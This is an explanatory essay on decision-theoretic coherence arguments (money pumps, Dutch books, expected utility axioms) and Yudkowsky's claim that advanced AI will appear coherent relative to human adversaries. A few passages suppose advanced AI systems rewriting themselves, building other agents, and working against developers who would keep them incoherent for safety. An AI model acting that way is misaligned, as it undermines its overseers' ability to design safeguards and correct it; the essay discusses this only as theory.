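# Must an advanced agent be fully coherent, or only safe from the adversaries it actually faces?

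## What do coherence arguments claim, and where does the adversary enter?

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. Each argument describes an agent whose preferences or degrees of belief do not fit together, and a series of trades or bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off than if it had done nothing. Philosophers and economists use these arguments to defend expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have also used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

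According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, the standard form of decision theory began with Leonard Savage in 1954, who built on Frank Ramsey (1931), Bruno de Finetti (1937), and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). The betting argument goes back to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant.

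### Preferences, credences and the four axioms

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. Its credence in a proposition is its degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1, and in the betting arguments this number doubles as a fair price: an agent with credence 0.3 in rain regards 30 cents as fair for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then a sum over the possible states of the world *s*:

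EU(*a*) = Σ credence(*s*) × utility(outcome of *a* in *s*)

Suppose our agent gives utility 10 to walking without an umbrella and staying dry, 8 to walking with one in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 8. Leaving it at home has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent takes it. An expected-utility maximiser is any agent whose choices fit such a calculation, whether or not it actually calculates anything. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility wouldn't change any choice.

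Von Neumann and Morgenstern came at this from the other end. They started with bare preferences over gambles and asked when such preferences amount to maximising something. A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, or over further gambles. Their probabilities were objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, where Ramsey and Savage used degrees of belief; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism allows either reading. Demski, in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists the four axioms:

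- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, and still cannot when a penny comes with the apple, violates it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. A drinker who ranks coffee above tea and tea above water must rank coffee above water.
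- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Someone who prefers 100 dollars to 1 dollar, and 1 dollar to death, satisfies this only if some risk of death is small enough to run for the other 99 dollars.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, with the same third thing as the alternative. Anyone who would rather holiday in Rome than in Oslo should rather hold a raffle ticket for Rome than one for Oslo in an otherwise identical draw.

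Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function. Nobody disputes the proof, but people disagree about why an agent should satisfy the axioms, or why anyone should expect it to. Completeness is an obvious target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require it to judge between every pair of options. Coherence arguments are meant to supply a reason to satisfy the axioms by showing what an agent stands to lose from each violation.

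### A money pump and a Dutch book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, shows how an agent can lose money by violating transitivity in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment. The agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay 50 dollars for a taxi each time it can move to a city it likes better. It starts in Berkeley, rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, where it is 150 dollars poorer and willing to repeat the trip. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. The round trip is also a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative, in this case staying in Berkeley, never does worse and sometimes does better.

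The agent in this story is short-sighted, judging each ride as if no other would follow. An agent that knew the whole schedule would see that a ride to San Jose leads on to Berkeley, which it likes less than San Francisco. It would therefore stay in San Francisco, having paid one fare for a move that it wanted. Gustafsson (2022) answers this objection with a different sequence of offers in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends expected utility theory by this method. Applied to the taxis, the driver announces three offers in advance, and the agent can accept at most one. First, it can pay the driver 50 dollars to go away. If it refuses, he offers a free ride to San Jose, and if it refuses that too, he offers a free ride to San Francisco.

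Foresight does not protect the agent here. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would accept the last offer and go to San Francisco. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it would accept the second offer and go to San Jose. But it would rather be in Berkeley with 50 dollars less than in San Jose, so it accepts the first offer and pays. It could have stayed in Berkeley for free by refusing all three offers.

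Inconsistent credences expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.60 to rain and 0.60 to no rain, so it values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at the same price. Each ticket looks fair to the agent on its own, because a 0.60 chance of gaining $0.40 and a 0.40 chance of losing $0.60 average to zero. But if a bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20, exactly one pays, and the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If the agent had priced each ticket at $0.40, the bookmaker could have bought both from it for $0.80 and collected $1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1.

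The rain case is an instance of the Dutch Book theorem. If an agent's prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a net loss. Under the axioms, no probability is negative, certainties have probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss, given some restrictions on what counts as a bet.

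Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the Allais paradox to build a separate money pump for agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. But the second pair of options is just the first pair with a coin flip in front, and the person gets nothing if the flip goes badly. So a person with both preferences will pay a penny before the flip to switch from the one-million gamble to the five-million gamble, and then, if the flip goes well, pay another penny to switch back. Compared with never switching, they lose two pennies if the flip goes well and one if it goes badly.

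Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of these conclusions is a theorem, because each rests on substantive assumptions that might be false.

### From rational agents to AI systems

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro saw that we have no reason to expect a system produced by some complicated process to obey axioms just because economists find them reasonable. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he therefore recast the axioms in terms of wasted resources. Anything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy, and he called something a "vulnerability" if it uses these up with no benefit by the system's own standards. In his original version of the three-city case, the agent wastes time and fuel by driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and round again, with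 no swindler involved. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every such vulnerability, and that a system with none left must behave as a rational economic agent. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions.

In Yudkowsky's looser version of the argument, the system doesn't need to have heard of the axioms. The system or its programmers only need to notice that it has spent $150 on circular taxi rides and treat that as a problem to fix.

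Laid out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that brings it a certain loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way, because developers, competition between systems and the systems' own self-improvement all work against costly mistakes.
3. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps people to predict what it will do.

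Exploitability and avoidance together imply that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that they will act as expected-utility maximisers. The deduction doesn't require informativeness, but without it the conclusion would not be useful.

### A losing trade exists, and someone can offer it

Two of these premises use the word "exploitable", and it may not mean the same thing in both. Exploitability is the claim that at least one possible series of trades exists that the agent would accept and lose by. Avoidance is a forecast about how pressure will affect a system, and that pressure comes from losses the system suffers or has reason to expect. Such losses require more than the existence of a losing series of trades. Somebody also has to find the series, offer it and profit from it, or the world has to produce the same offers by accident.

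In a 2007 talk, Omohundro argued that evolution enforces rationality only in situations that actually occur. His example was a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If the world were full of such bumpers, he said, natural selection would have removed the habit. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied the same limit to markets, which create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. He thought that a self-improving AI would be different, because it would look for all its possible vulnerabilities and remove them wherever doing so did not take too many resources. That condition matters because a system that counts its resources carefully will leave an inconsistency alone if removing it would use more resources than anyone could ever extract from it.

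Gustafsson opens his book with an example of an exploiter who has everything needed to exploit someone. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer because it pays a lot more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige, and prefers the original full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate holds the full professorship again and is $60 poorer.

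The dean knows the candidate's preferences because somebody has told him. He needs very little computation, since a loop of three contracts is easy to spot, but other inconsistencies are harder to find. Yudkowsky describes an agent that prices a ticket on Q at 0.60, a ticket on R at 0.70 with a refund if Q fails, and a ticket on both at 0.20. None of these prices looks absurd. Only someone who multiplies 0.60 by 0.70 and gets 0.42 will see that the ticket on both is too cheap. That person can sell the agent ten of each of the other two tickets, buy ten of the cheap one, and make at least a dollar however Q and R turn out. In harder cases the bettor would have to establish a very complicated logical truth before knowing which side of a bet to take.

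The dean also has access, because he controls the contracts and the candidate will deal with him. An agent that declines to bet, or deals only with people it trusts, can be inconsistent to any degree without losing anything. Some schemes also need capital. A bookmaker who buys both weather tickets at 0.40 has to put up 80 cents for every dollar of payout and wait until the weather is known. Finally, the dean has a motive, since he can make 60 dollars in a few minutes. Someone who could earn more by honest trade, or by plain fraud, has little reason to look for cycles in another agent's preferences.

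The taxi case is a partial exception to this. Three ordinary drivers who know nothing about the agent, each selling one ride, will together collect the 150 dollars. An agent can lose money to standing offers without anyone intending to exploit it, but only where its inconsistency happens to match what is on sale.

Gustafsson would consider most of these questions irrelevant. He holds that whether you are rational should not depend on the situation you happen to be in, so the odds of ever meeting a money pump do not matter. That is a reasonable view of rationality, but it does not help predict what an AI system will be like, because whatever shapes the system can respond only to losses that occur or that the system foresees.

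### Unexploitability relative to a class of adversaries

A definition of unexploitability can account for the exploiter's limits. It needs an adversary class, which is a set of opponents with stated computing power, knowledge, access and capital, and a tolerance, which is the largest loss one is prepared to ignore. An agent has relative unexploitability if no adversary in the class can find and carry out a strategy that profits from the agent's inconsistencies by more than the tolerance. Motive determines which adversaries will try, but a cautious definition assumes that they all will.

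In symbols, let *K* be the class, let *S*(*k*) be the strategies that adversary *k* can find, afford and get the chance to use, let *G*(*s*) be the profit that strategy *s* is sure to make from the agent in every possible state of the world, and let *ε* be the tolerance. The condition is

*G*(*s*) ≤ *ε* for every *k* in *K* and every *s* in *S*(*k*).

The phrase "in every possible state of the world" excludes losses that arise because the exploiter knows more than the agent. Even a perfectly consistent agent can lose money to a bettor who already knows tomorrow's weather. Gustafsson similarly stipulates that the exploiter knows nothing about what will happen that the agent doesn't also know. Guaranteed profit is only the simplest measure, and one could use average or long-run profit instead.

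Suppose the agent that prices rain and no rain at 0.60 each also prices a one-dollar ticket on a long logical truth at 0.50, and that the tolerance is 25 cents. If bettors can trade only one ticket of each kind and cannot evaluate the formula, the agent passes, because the most they can be sure of winning is 20 cents from the weather tickets. With the same prices, it fails if they can trade two tickets of each kind, because the weather tickets then yield 40 cents. It also fails if they can trade only one of each but have a program that proves the formula, because they can buy that ticket for 50 cents and collect a dollar. The tolerance also depends on a limit on stakes, since at fixed prices a bettor with enough money can multiply a 20-cent profit past any threshold, unless the loss is measured per dollar staked.

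Safety from a larger class of adversaries is a stronger demand. If every adversary in *K* also belongs to a wider class *L*, then an agent that is safe from *L* is safe from *K*, but an agent that is safe from *K* may not be safe from *L*, as happens when the theorem-proving bettors join. Lowering the tolerance also strengthens the demand. At the limit, with an adversary for every possible strategy and a tolerance of zero, the condition is that no series of trades guarantees a profit against the agent, whoever is actually present. For credences, the Dutch Book theorem and its converse make this condition equivalent to obeying the axioms of probability. For preferences, it amounts to maximising expected utility only if every step from an axiom to a money pump is valid. Full coherence here means this limit, where the agent is consistent with one probability function and one utility function,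 so that no possible adversary could force a sure loss. Yudkowsky's claim about advanced AI is much weaker, since the class he has in mind is human beings.

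## What does the relative version say, and who proposed it?

Yudkowsky proposed the relative version around 2015 in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the Arbital entry that contains the taxi rides. He argues that once some process has improved an agent far enough, people will no longer be able to correctly predict any specific large inconsistency in its behavior. He does not predict that advanced agents will be perfectly consistent, because he accepts that this would take more computation than any limited agent has.

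### Why visible inconsistencies should disappear

Yudkowsky argues that strong, general pressure to improve an agent will tend to work against losses like the $150 spent on circular taxi rides, whatever form the pressure takes. An agent that plans ahead will prefer to keep its money. Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, will favour a policy that skips the rides, and an evolutionary process will give that policy a higher score. He adds that this holds if other things are equal and fixing the behaviour takes a reasonable amount of computation.

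Many inconsistencies will survive because of the cost condition. To make all its credences fit together, an agent would have to work out every logical relation between the propositions it has opinions about, which no physical system could do. To identify which inconsistencies will go, Yudkowsky compares the agent with the humans who watch it. If humans can predict an inconsistency, the calculation that reveals it must be easy enough for humans to do, so a more powerful agent can do it too and correct itself first. If the inconsistency is also big enough for humans to care about, it harms the agent enough to justify that small effort. The agent should therefore have already removed any inconsistency that is both predictable and significant.

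The step from prediction to repair is easier to accept for beliefs than for behaviour. An agent that learns it overestimates distances can scale its estimates down. A habit may be harder to change. Some smokers can predict exactly when they will next smoke, even though they don't want to. The other step compares what humans find worth noticing with what the agent loses, which are different things. An inconsistency could matter a great deal to the people who work with an agent even if the agent loses nothing by it.

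### A theorem and its lemma

Yudkowsky tests the argument on a case where even a very capable agent gives inconsistent answers. Let A be a theorem the agent has not yet proved, and let B be a lemma, a smaller result that would help prove it. Somebody asks how probable A is, and the agent answers, say, 0.30. They then ask how probable it is that A and B are both true. This question makes the agent consider B and see how it would lead to A, so it answers 0.50. But A and B cannot both be true unless A is true, so the second probability should never be higher than the first.

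An observer can see that the agent's answers have shifted in a forbidden direction without any new evidence from outside. This is not quite the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a combination as likelier than one of its parts, because the agent never holds both opinions at once. If asked about A again, it would now answer at least 0.50.

A bettor could profit from the shift. He buys a one-dollar ticket on A for 30 cents, asks about the lemma, and then sells the agent a one-dollar ticket on "A and B" for 50 cents. His ticket pays whenever the one he sold does, so he is guaranteed at least 20 cents. An investor who buys shares at 30 and sells them at 50 after good news makes a similar profit, and nobody would call the market inconsistent. But the bettor can foresee which way the price will move because he is the one who will mention the lemma, and without that foresight his first purchase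 would be a gamble.

No limited agent can think of every useful lemma before anyone asks, so Yudkowsky looks for a weaker claim that is consistent with the example. He offers two candidates. The first is that a standard of rationality exists for agents with limited computing power, and that advanced agents will appear to humans to obey it strictly. Such a standard would need rules for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. It might not count the change from 0.30 to 0.50 as a fault, since the agent thought between the two answers. The second candidate is that humans will be unable to predict any particular large violation, including the lemma case, though they may spot one afterwards.

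Yudkowsky finds the limited standard of rationality quite plausible, but he cannot say what it is. Until someone specifies it, nobody can check an agent's behaviour against it or use it to make forecasts. He therefore thinks practical conclusions should probably rest on the claim that humans cannot predict large violations. This makes his version relative, because a cleverer observer might predict violations that humans would miss.

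When the adversary class is humanity, he specifies the tolerance only with the word "large". He also doesn't settle whether the humans may use machines to help them look, and the claim is much stronger if they may.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency applies the same comparison to an agent's mistakes in general. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The definition covers both the agent's estimates (epistemic efficiency) and its choices (instrumental efficiency).

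An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. If you ask a superintelligent system how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, its answer will certainly be wrong, but you should not expect to know that it is 10 per cent too high. The system could also use any reasoning that led you to that conclusion, and would already have corrected its answer.

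Yudkowsky models this on the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. These prices are often wrong and later correct sharply, yet he holds that nobody can reliably predict 10 per cent changes in large American companies' share prices a month ahead. If an uncle boasts that he saw a rise coming, it is sensible to doubt him. Yudkowsky wants people to be at least as doubtful when a human claims to know better than an efficient agent.

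An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Markets offer no comparison here, because a share price doesn't choose between plans. Chess does. An ordinary player who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is good, or that the move he expected was bad. Yudkowsky did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might still find an improvement. So the same program can be efficient relative to one person and inefficient relative to another. (Whether a weaker player can actually beat such a program is a separate question, and one for experiment.)

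The definition gives people a way to reject bad forecasts. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built to make paperclips will follow plan X, and you have a plan Y that you think would make more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to you, the prediction is probably wrong. If the AI does follow X, either Y has a flaw you missed or X works better than you thought.

An agent can be coherent without being efficient. Someone who gives every fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads and a 0.1 chance of tails has coherent credences, so no set of bets on a single toss guarantees a profit against him. But anyone who knows about coins can predict his mistakes and win money from him on average. Instrumental efficiency does rule out every money pump that humans could find, because humans can also think of refusing the trades, which would leave the agent richer. Efficiency relative to humans is therefore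 a stronger property than having no inconsistency that humans can exploit.

Epistemic efficiency may be too strong an assumption. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one commenter reads it as "smarter in every way" and objects that most arguments about superintelligence concern systems that are smarter than humans only in some ways. Someone replying concedes that a conclusion often requires less than efficiency. The objection also applies to the argument about coherence, because an agent can pre-empt a human's prediction only if it reasons at least as well as the human about the matter in question. Where it reasons worse, humans may be able to keep predicting its inconsistencies.

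### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls an advanced agent coherent "from our perspective" may mean any of these:

1. Humans cannot predict its incoherence.
2. Humans cannot profit from its incoherence.
3. Humans should reason about it as if it were coherent.

Yudkowsky's comparison supports the claim about prediction. The claim about profit also requires assuming that nobody can profit from an inconsistency without predicting it. That is usually true, because nobody can design a money pump around a flaw they don't know about. But the three taxi drivers collected their $150 without knowing anything about their passenger. A patient bettor could also offer the agent thousands of bets that he cannot lose, such as complicated bundles of tickets that cost $1.05 and always pay exactly a dollar, and see which ones it accepts. He wouldn't need to predict where the agent will make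 a mistake. The inference therefore holds only if the agent is consistent enough to survive that kind of search or repairs each flaw after the first few losses.

The reverse step is no safer, because people can often see a mistake without being able to make money from it. A company's share price commonly rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Yudkowsky infers in the Arbital entry on efficiency that many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, and that it persisted because correcting it earned them nothing. Similarly, house buyers may be sure that a house is overpriced but have no way to bet against that particular house. An agent's inconsistency could likewise be common knowledge, and the agent could still lose nothing by it if nobody can trade on it.

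Yudkowsky describes a final implicit step in his argument, from prediction to modelling, in which humans who cannot predict an agent's specific violations of coherence should reason about it as if it had none. He knew of no relevant case where this would fail, though he counts it as a possible gap. Such a case is not hard to construct. Suppose an agent acts inconsistently in 1 per cent of its decisions, at random, so nobody can predict which. Coherent behaviour is the best forecast for any single decision, and is right 99 times in 100. But the chance of no lapse in 300 decisions is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A plan that needs the agent to be coherent throughout would almost certainly fail, though nobody could predict where. Treating an agent as coherent also doesn't tell anyone what its goals are, or whether it has goals in the ordinary sense.

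The claim about profit supports the claim about modelling even less, because an agent can also avoid being exploited by refusing to bet.

Shorter statements of the argument tend to shift between these claims. In one of them, people should not expect to notice any failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice any failure that they could. If the agent leaves a failure alone because repairing it isn't worth the trouble, people will at least not notice any failure they could exploit, so they should model the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. The claim about noticing is already stronger than Yudkowsky's, since a human who has heard both of the agent's answers about the theorem can notice that they clash. The fallback claim is about profiting from a failure instead of predicting it, and the conclusion is about how people should model the agent.

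Other versions don't refer to a human observer. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards, and so will be at least roughly coherent. This sets a rough limit on all of the agent's inconsistency, whereas Yudkowsky's version limits only the inconsistencies that humans can foresee.

Under a more recent proposal from academic philosophy, an agent has to be coherent only in some situations. Acting as an expected-utility maximiser everywhere is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, and much of the effort would go into guarding against offers that nobody will make. It is easier to maximise expected utility only where exploitation is most likely. Since advanced AI will operate in a world of humans, it might become immune to the kinds of exploitation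 that humans are capable of, and so act as an expected-utility maximiser in most of its dealings with them.

This proposal concerns how the agent acts, so it could be true even if nobody were watching. It also allows the agent to be incoherent elsewhere, for instance when dealing with other AI systems. But it relies on the inference that an agent people cannot exploit for profit will fit the model of an expected utility maximiser. That inference works only if the agent protects itself by maximising expected utility. An agent that refused suspicious trades instead would be just as safe from people but would not fit the model.

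### The gaps that Yudkowsky lists

Yudkowsky presents his conclusion as a default expectation, and the Arbital entry names several ways it could fail. One is that some predictable inconsistencies may not harm the agent, so removing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing. For example, a system that has to pick between two of three equally good servers might always pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, but never give anything up to switch. Humans could predict these circular choices, but could not use them to make the system give anything up or end up with an outcome it likes less. If such cases exist, the claim about prediction is false as a general rule, but the claim about profit still holds.

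A training process might also produce a highly capable agent without removing a particular inconsistency. No process can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so any remaining inconsistency would probably appear in unfamiliar situations. It would last only if the agent also overlooked or tolerated it, because otherwise the agent would modify itself to remove it.

The entry's title contains another premise, that the agent is "sufficiently optimized". Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect this, either of which would be enough. The practical ways to build a powerful agent tend to involve strong and general pressure to perform well, and they expect a powerful agent to apply the same pressure to itself. To build an exception, someone would have to run known algorithms with a great deal of computing power, then stop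 the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. They think the second step would be harder. Such a system could be powerful and still incoherent in ways that people can predict.

Finally, there may be some better way to reason than probability theory and decision theory, and an agent that used it might break their rules. Yudkowsky points out that humanity hasn't existed long enough to rule this out. But this would help humans predict a specific inconsistency only if they knew the better theory and it led the agent to do something like pay for circular taxi rides. He adds that an advanced agent certainly won't use exact probability theory, because it requires too much computation. If it uses anything of the kind, it will use some limited substitute, and nobody yet knows how that substitute behaves.

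Yudkowsky's practical advice depends on how far one trusts the argument. If it is probably right, forecasts about advanced agents in general should not include specific, visible inconsistencies. If it is less than nearly certain, someone who needed an incoherent agent for safety might be able to build one, though they would have to counter both training pressures and the agent's own efforts to improve itself. In that case, he also warns developers against relying on an agent to become coherent unless they have other safeguards.

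## Does a Dutch book matter if nobody is there to offer it?

Yudkowsky's version of the argument lets an agent keep any inconsistency that humans cannot foresee. Whether that is reasonable depends on what is wrong with being inconsistent, and philosophers have given two answers. On the practical reading of a Dutch book argument, the fault is that the agent risks losing money. On the diagnostic reading, the agent is mistaken even if nobody offers it a bet, because it values one thing in two ways, and the possible loss only makes the mistake easy to see.

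### One payoff at two prices

In *Coherence*, Skyrms (1987) describes a bookmaker who sets a price of one ounce of gold for a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the same price for an identical contract on another horse, Molly. But he sets a price of four ounces for a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two single contracts for two ounces, sell him the combined one for four, and repeat the trades.

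The two single contracts together pay exactly what the combined contract pays, however the race ends, so the bookmaker values the same payoff at both two ounces and four. On the practical reading, this matters because he is running out of gold. On the diagnostic reading, the inconsistent valuation is itself the problem, and he would have it even if no customer ever came.

Skyrms finds the diagnostic reading in Ramsey. Ramsey said that if a person broke the laws of probability, his choice would depend on how someone described the options to him, which Ramsey called "absurd". Ramsey mentions a cunning bettor only after making this point, and Skyrms calls the bettor a "dramatic device". *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes a blunter passage from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis said there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and you can refuse to do business with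 any you see coming. He objected to holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which he thought irrational whether or not it was risky.

The practical reading has serious problems as a proof that everyone must be consistent. One is the shortage of bookmakers. Another is Alan Hájek's "Czech book", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which inconsistent credences lead to a sure gain instead of a sure loss. An agent with credence 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain makes a sure 20 cents if a customer buys both one-dollar tickets from it for $1.20. Hájek replies that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair, so a consistent agent would accept this trade too. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the practice of condemning beliefs or preferences for the losing choices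 they lead to.

In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to defend the practical reading by supposing that the agent cannot refuse bets. Their agent must post odds and then let an opponent choose the stakes and the side. If the opponent also plays perfectly to win, inconsistent odds are ruinous. But Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pointed out in 1979 that an opponent may lack the logical knowledge needed to exploit them.

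When an agent is forced to bet, the safest odds to post can also differ from its reasonable beliefs. Suppose the agent knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if the agent posts a price of 50 cents on a one-dollar ticket, an opponent who knows the answer is certain to win 50 cents. If it posts zero or a dollar, it might be right, in which case it loses nothing.

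### Where the diagnosis needs help

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends the diagnostic reading and calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". He considers Frederic Schick's objection that two bets together may not be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Suppose a traveller has $2, the bus costs $1 and a taxi costs $6. She would stake $1 to win $6 if a die shows six, and she would make the same bet on five. But she won't make both bets, because if she lost both she would have to walk. She seems sensible, yet she values the two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values.

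Armendt replies that the dollar amounts leave out the walk, so the payoffs should include everything she cares about. He adds that the most natural remaining reasons for values not to add up are also reasons to think that a person's credence changes with the size of the stakes, which he finds implausible. Skyrms replaces sums of money with sums of utility, and says that a serious critic of Dutch book arguments must therefore attack utility theory as well. That seems right, but then the diagnosis depends on much of the theory that people use it to support.

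Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but thinks Ramsey and Skyrms wrongly place the fault in the agent's preferences between bets. An agent could have beliefs about the world but no preferences, and something would still be wrong with it if it were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". Christensen proposes that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, whether or not the agent wants to bet. If someone could work out how to inflict a sure loss at those odds without checking any facts about the world, the odds are defective and so are the beliefs behind them.

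Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, gives another reason why a merely possible loss should matter. He imagines a twin who has the agent's credences but cares only about the money from the bet at hand, and who does meet the bookmaker and is sure to lose. Nothing is wrong with the twin's desires or its way of deciding, so the fault must lie in its credences, which are also the agent's. Christensen later used similar agents who want only money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault may lie in the combination of credences and desires, since credences that do badly with one set of desires might do no harm with another.

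### What each reading does to the relative version

On the practical reading, it makes sense to consider adversaries with limited abilities. The agent needs full coherence only in the extreme case where it cannot refuse to bet and its opponent never misses an opportunity to exploit it. If the opponent is weaker, or the agent can decline bets, it can tolerate some inconsistencies.

On the diagnostic reading, whether an agent is coherent doesn't depend on which class of adversaries we consider. Skyrms's bookmaker values the same payoff at two prices even if all his customers are too bad at arithmetic to exploit him. Relative unexploitability is then a test of which inconsistencies are harmless, and an agent that passes it may still be inconsistent in many ways.

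Defenders of the diagnostic reading allow that some inconsistencies may not be worth removing. Armendt says that an inconsistency may be minor, or that a large enough reward may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that for most agents it would be hopeless and counterproductive to try to remove the inconsistencies that come from missing a subtle logical truth. It also suggests that some of these may not involve giving one thing two different values. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may give it a credence below 1, and so break the rule that necessary truths get probability 1, without holding two opinions about anything.

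The practical reading is more useful for forecasting how agents will develop, because losses can cause an agent to change. An inconsistency between two valuations that causes no loss will go away only if the agent checks for such inconsistencies and cares about them for their own sake. Skyrms warns against using the cunning bettor to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability when the real objection is logical. Treating a merely possible bettor as a present threat is a similar mistake in arguments about advanced AI.

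### Seeing the pump coming

Schick argued in 1986 that an agent with circular preferences can stop trading once it sees where the offers are leading. Patrick Maher, drawing on work by Isaac Levi, argued similarly that an agent facing a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time will see it coming and decline to bet. Skyrms answered in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993) that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake.

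Schick's objection works against the simplest pumps, but others exploit even an agent that foresees everything. In arguments of this general kind, as Wlodek Rabinowicz describes them, a clever bookie exploits the agent without knowing more than the agent does. In a pump he devised, the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses.

The agent from the taxi rides starts in Berkeley. It prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. A driver plans to offer it a free ride to San Francisco, then a free ride to San Jose, then a ride back to Berkeley for 50 dollars. He announces that he will make exactly three offers, and that if the agent refuses a ride, his next offer will be the same ride.

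The agent reasons backwards. It will accept whatever the third offer is, since each ride goes somewhere it likes better.

- If it accepts the first ride, it can then accept San Jose, after which it will pay to go home, or refuse, after which it will accept San Jose when the driver repeats the offer. It prefers being home without the 50 dollars to being in San Jose, so it accepts San Jose and pays for the ride home.
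- If it refuses the first ride, the driver offers San Francisco again. Accepting leads on to San Jose, and refusing leads to San Francisco on the third offer. It prefers San Jose, so it accepts and ends up there.

At the start, then, the agent is really choosing between San Jose and Berkeley without the 50 dollars. It prefers Berkeley, so it takes the first ride and pays for a round trip it foresaw.

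In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects that this calculation requires the agent to trust its own future choices even in situations it could reach only by choosing irrationally. His own pump, in which the driver begins by asking for 50 dollars to go away, requires less trust, because the rational choice is to pay at once, which ends the exchange. If the agent's preferences would also stay the same when a penny is added to an option, a longer series of offers can cost it more than a million dollars.

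These pumps demand more of the exploiter, however. The three taxi drivers needed to know nothing about their short-sighted passenger, but to exploit an agent with foresight, one driver has to know the whole circle of preferences, announce a schedule in advance and be believed, including about free rides that he may never have to give. So foresight protects the agent from many adversaries, though not from all of them. (Some philosophers think that an agent could also escape by making a plan and sticking to it.)

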